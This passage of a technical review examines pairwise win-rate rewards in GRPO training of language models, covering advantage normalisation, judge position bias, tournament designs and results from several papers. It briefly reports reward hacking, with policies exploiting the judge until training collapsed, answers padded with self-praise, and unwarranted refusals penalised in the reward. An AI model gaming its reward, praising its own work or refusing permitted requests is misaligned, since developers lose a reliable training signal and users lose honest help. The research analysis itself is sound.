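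Part of that speed probably comes from larger updates. Choi and colleagues show that their advantages make the expected squared size of the gradient's noise larger than GRPO's by a factor of

$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

For groups of eight, this is 1.71, which has much the same effect as raising the learning rate by 31%. The paper also reports that KL divergence grew faster. Comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence, or rescaling the ranks to a standard deviation of 1, would show how much of the gain comes from ignoring the margins.

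### The same advantages for every strict ranking

Wang and colleagues argue that win rates help because they spread from 0 to 1 and so have a larger standard deviation than clustered scores. But group normalisation removes this difference, so the squares of the normalised advantages always add up to $G$, however widely the rewards were spread.

If a judge ranks four answers without ties or contradictions, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the normalised advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. These advantages are the same whether the answers differ greatly in quality or barely at all. *ArenaFlow* (2026), which trains agents on tournament results, has the same property because it converts ranks to evenly spaced rewards before normalising.

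Win rates stop an outlier from hiding the differences among the other answers. They also limit the largest advantage in a strict ranking to $\sqrt{3(G-1)/(G+1)}$, which is 1.53 for eight answers and stays below $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ for any group size. With raw scores, an outlier's advantage can reach 2.65 in a group of eight.

The drawback appears when several answers are almost equal. The table shows the advantages for two groups of scores under different rewards. The soft win rate replaces each pairwise verdict with the sigmoid of the score difference, so it is PAR using the other answers in the group as references.

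| Reward and scaling | Scores 3.00, 3.01, 3.02, 6.00 | Scores 3.00, 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, divided by standard deviation | −0.59, −0.58, −0.57, 1.73 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Hard win rates, divided | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Hard win rates with ties below 0.1, divided | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Soft win rates, divided | −0.59, −0.58, −0.57, 1.73 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
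| Soft win rates, mean subtracted only | −0.15, −0.15, −0.15, 0.45 | −0.005, −0.002, 0.002, 0.005 |

In the first group, hard win rates are worse than raw scores because they push the policy towards the answer that scored 3.02 and strongly away from the one that scored 3.00, though the reward model barely distinguishes them. In the second group, hard win rates and raw scores amplify the differences equally. Hard win rates therefore amplify noise when the gaps between answers are smaller than the judge's errors, but they are useful when the order is reliable and only the sizes of the gaps are arbitrary.

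Soft probabilities fix the problem in the first group but not in the second, which still needs mean-only scaling or a floor on the standard deviation. Allowing ties removes the second group from training altogether, but one doubtful verdict can then decide the whole update. If five of six comparisons are ties and the judge picks a winner in the sixth, that winner gets an advantage of 1.41 and the loser −1.41. The formula for $w_i$ above would also have to change to count a tie as half a win for each answer.

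A judge's comparisons contain some information about its uncertainty that scores do not. If eight answers are equally good and the judge picks at random, its verdicts often contradict one another, and the win rates have a typical standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.33 for a consistent ranking. Win rates computed from scores never reflect such contradictions, because numbers always fall into a consistent order. Dividing the win rates by their standard deviation discards this information.

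Wang and colleagues tested Pref-GRPO against bad verdicts by reversing each verdict with a probability of 10%. The UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. But random reversals are less dangerous than a consistent bias, because they change an image's expected win rate from $w$ to $0.1 + 0.8w$, and normalisation cancels a change of that form, leaving only extra noise. If a judge slightly prefers the darker of two otherwise equal images, it ranks a group of near-equal images by darkness, and the darkest gets the largest advantage. Win rates protect against a small bias only where real differences in quality are larger than the bias.

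### Rivals from the group or a fixed anchor

Comparing every pair in a group of $G$ answers takes $G(G-1)/2$ judgements, a number that grows quickly with group size. Other designs compare each answer with only one other answer. The table compares these designs for a group of eight answers.

| Opponent | Comparisons | Group's average win rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every other answer in the group | 28, or 56 in both orders | Always 0.5 | Cost |
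| One answer picked at random from the group | 7 | About 0.5 over many groups | A very good or bad pick distorts the whole group |
| A fixed anchor answer, written beforehand | 8 | Win rate against the anchor | The policy outgrows the anchor |

The extra comparisons add more time when the judge has longer outputs to read. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, comparing all pairs raised the time spent on rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step with eight images per prompt, and from 5 to 22 seconds with 16. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write research reports, and the whole run took 89 hours with all-pairs comparisons, compared with 11 hours when each report was scored separately.

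A knockout tournament needs only seven matches for eight answers, but a strong answer may meet a stronger one in the first round and finish level with the worst. Yang and colleagues reduce this problem by repeating the tournament with new pairings. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, instead use a preliminary ranking to keep the strongest answers apart until later rounds. They produce this ranking by comparing every answer with an anchor, which the policy generates by always choosing the likeliest token. They found that ranking by this comparison alone loses detail, because it measures each answer's distance from the anchor but doesn't separate similar answers well.

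Judges also tend to favour an answer for its position. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Writing-Zero* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the first answer the higher score in about 60% of balanced creative-writing comparisons. A fixed anchor makes this bias fairly easy to correct. If the anchor comes first in every comparison for a prompt, the bias shifts all the rewards in the group by about the same amount, and subtracting the group mean removes the shift.

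Comparisons within the group can't use this trick, since one member of each pair has to come first. Zhang and colleagues judge each pair in both orders and add the scores, which doubles the number of judge requests. Pref-GRPO's count of 112 requests for four groups of eight implies that it judges each pair in only one order, so any position bias in its judge adds noise to the win rates.

The choice of opponent also determines whether the reward curve shows progress. Each comparison within the group has one winner and one loser, so the average win rate stays at one half however good the answers become. Yang and colleagues therefore use their reward curve only to check that the reward calculation works, and judge progress on a separate benchmark. With a fixed anchor, as in PAR, the average reward rises when the policy improves.

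The other responses in the group improve along with the policy, so the incentive to score higher does not shrink during training as it does with PAR's fixed references. If the judge has a flaw, exploiting it is rewarded as much late in training as at the start.

### Results with language models

Jia and colleagues use one randomly chosen answer from each group as a temporary reference. An answer gets an advantage of 1 if the judge prefers it to the reference and −1 otherwise, with no division by the standard deviation. To guard against unrepresentative references, they skip a prompt during training if the average advantage is above 0.6 or below −0.6. They considered taking the reference from an earlier round of answers, but the policy improved so quickly that old answers became too weak. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) also uses a random group member as the reference to train a model to write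 stories.

Jia and colleagues compared this method with GRPO using an ordinary reward model's scores, starting both from an untuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On their own writing test, the pairwise method scored 3.84 and the score-based method scored 2.83. The score-based policy also added long explanations of why its answer was good, averaging 417 units of length, compared with 58 for the pairwise policy. Some of the score-based policy's answers became unreadable, yet that policy scored higher on WritingBench, a public benchmark.

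On a set of creative-writing pairs, the pairwise judge picked the preferred answer 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the ordinary reward model. Accuracy on stored pairs is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge holds up when a policy is trained against it. But the experiment changed both the judge and the transform, so it's unclear which one helped. The pairwise method's advantage also shrank when both methods started from a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning. Human raters then preferred the pairwise policy's answer in 28 pairs and the other policy's in 18, a difference that could be due to chance, and rated the answers equal in 120 pairs.

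Yang and colleagues kept the judge fixed and varied how they converted its judgments into rewards. After one epoch, all-pairs win rates gave a score of 46.25 on Deep Research Bench, compared with 42.79 for the best method that scored reports separately. After two epochs, the lead was gone, with scores of 50.57 and 50.71 respectively. Repeated tournaments did better, reaching 55.09 in the best setting, but their results were erratic. With matches between four reports at a time, running the tournament two, three and four times gave first-epoch scores of 49.99, 42.60 and 49.90. Nothing obvious explains why three would be worse than both two and four, so differences of several points may be due to chance. The main evaluation also used the same model as the training judge, so it could miss reward hacking.

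A judge that scores answers separately can also do well if it learns from comparisons. In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained such a judge on preference pairs and used its scores to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The model's accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, rose from 47.9% to 54.0%, more than with one of the two pairwise judges they tested. With four scores per answer, accuracy reached 56.6%, higher than with either pairwise judge. Judging took 210 seconds per training step, compared with 560 for a pairwise judge. But exam questions have right answers, which may make separate scores more reliable than they would be for essays.

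Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes pairwise verdicts at a much larger scale, in the training of Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. To make Beam more helpful in conversation, Reflection used GRPO to train a separate model, which Beam later learned to imitate. A judge compared each of the separate model's answers with a fixed anchor answer and gave one of five verdicts, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured, which became a reward between 0 and 1. The judge saw the two answers in the same order throughout each prompt's group, so that position bias would cancel. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) also uses graded verdicts, with a judge that compares two answers on a scale from −2 to 2.

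Reflection found that these verdicts worked better than separate scores, which confined each group to about a quarter of the reward range. They also worked better than rewards taken from the judge's preference logits, the raw numbers behind its choice. The logits saturated, giving nearly the maximum reward to answers that were slightly better than the anchor or no better at all, even though logits can express finer degrees of preference than five levels.

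A soft probability therefore helps only if it is well calibrated. If a judge assigns 97% probability to one response when the difference is trivial, the reward is nearly the same as under a hard verdict. On a scale with evenly spaced levels, "slightly favoured" would earn 0.75 instead. PAR has the same weakness when its reward model is overconfident. Reflection gives no figures for its comparison of reward types, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

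Anchor answers that were too easy to beat saturated the reward from the start of training, and those from mid-sized models saturated it by the end. Reflection chose the anchors from several models' answers, checked them for factual errors and outdated claims, and dropped the 2.6% of prompts for which no answer passed.

Pairwise verdicts alone did not prevent reward hacking. Reflection's first attempt improved early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the judge, and the second soon stopped improving. The final version used a stronger judge and stronger anchors, subtracted a length penalty, and lowered the reward for needless follow-up questions, self-praise and unwarranted refusals. A separate judge, calibrated on human preferences, predicted that the finished Beam would beat a rival model, GLM 5.2, 56.5% of the time. In human ratings, Beam won 56.3% of the time.

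That agreement depended on fresh human labels, which Reflection collected every two weeks on answers from the latest checkpoints. For early checkpoints, people's preferences depended most on how fully an answer covered the request. As the model improved, focus became more important. A judge calibrated only at the start would have kept rewarding fuller answers after people had begun to prefer more focused ones.
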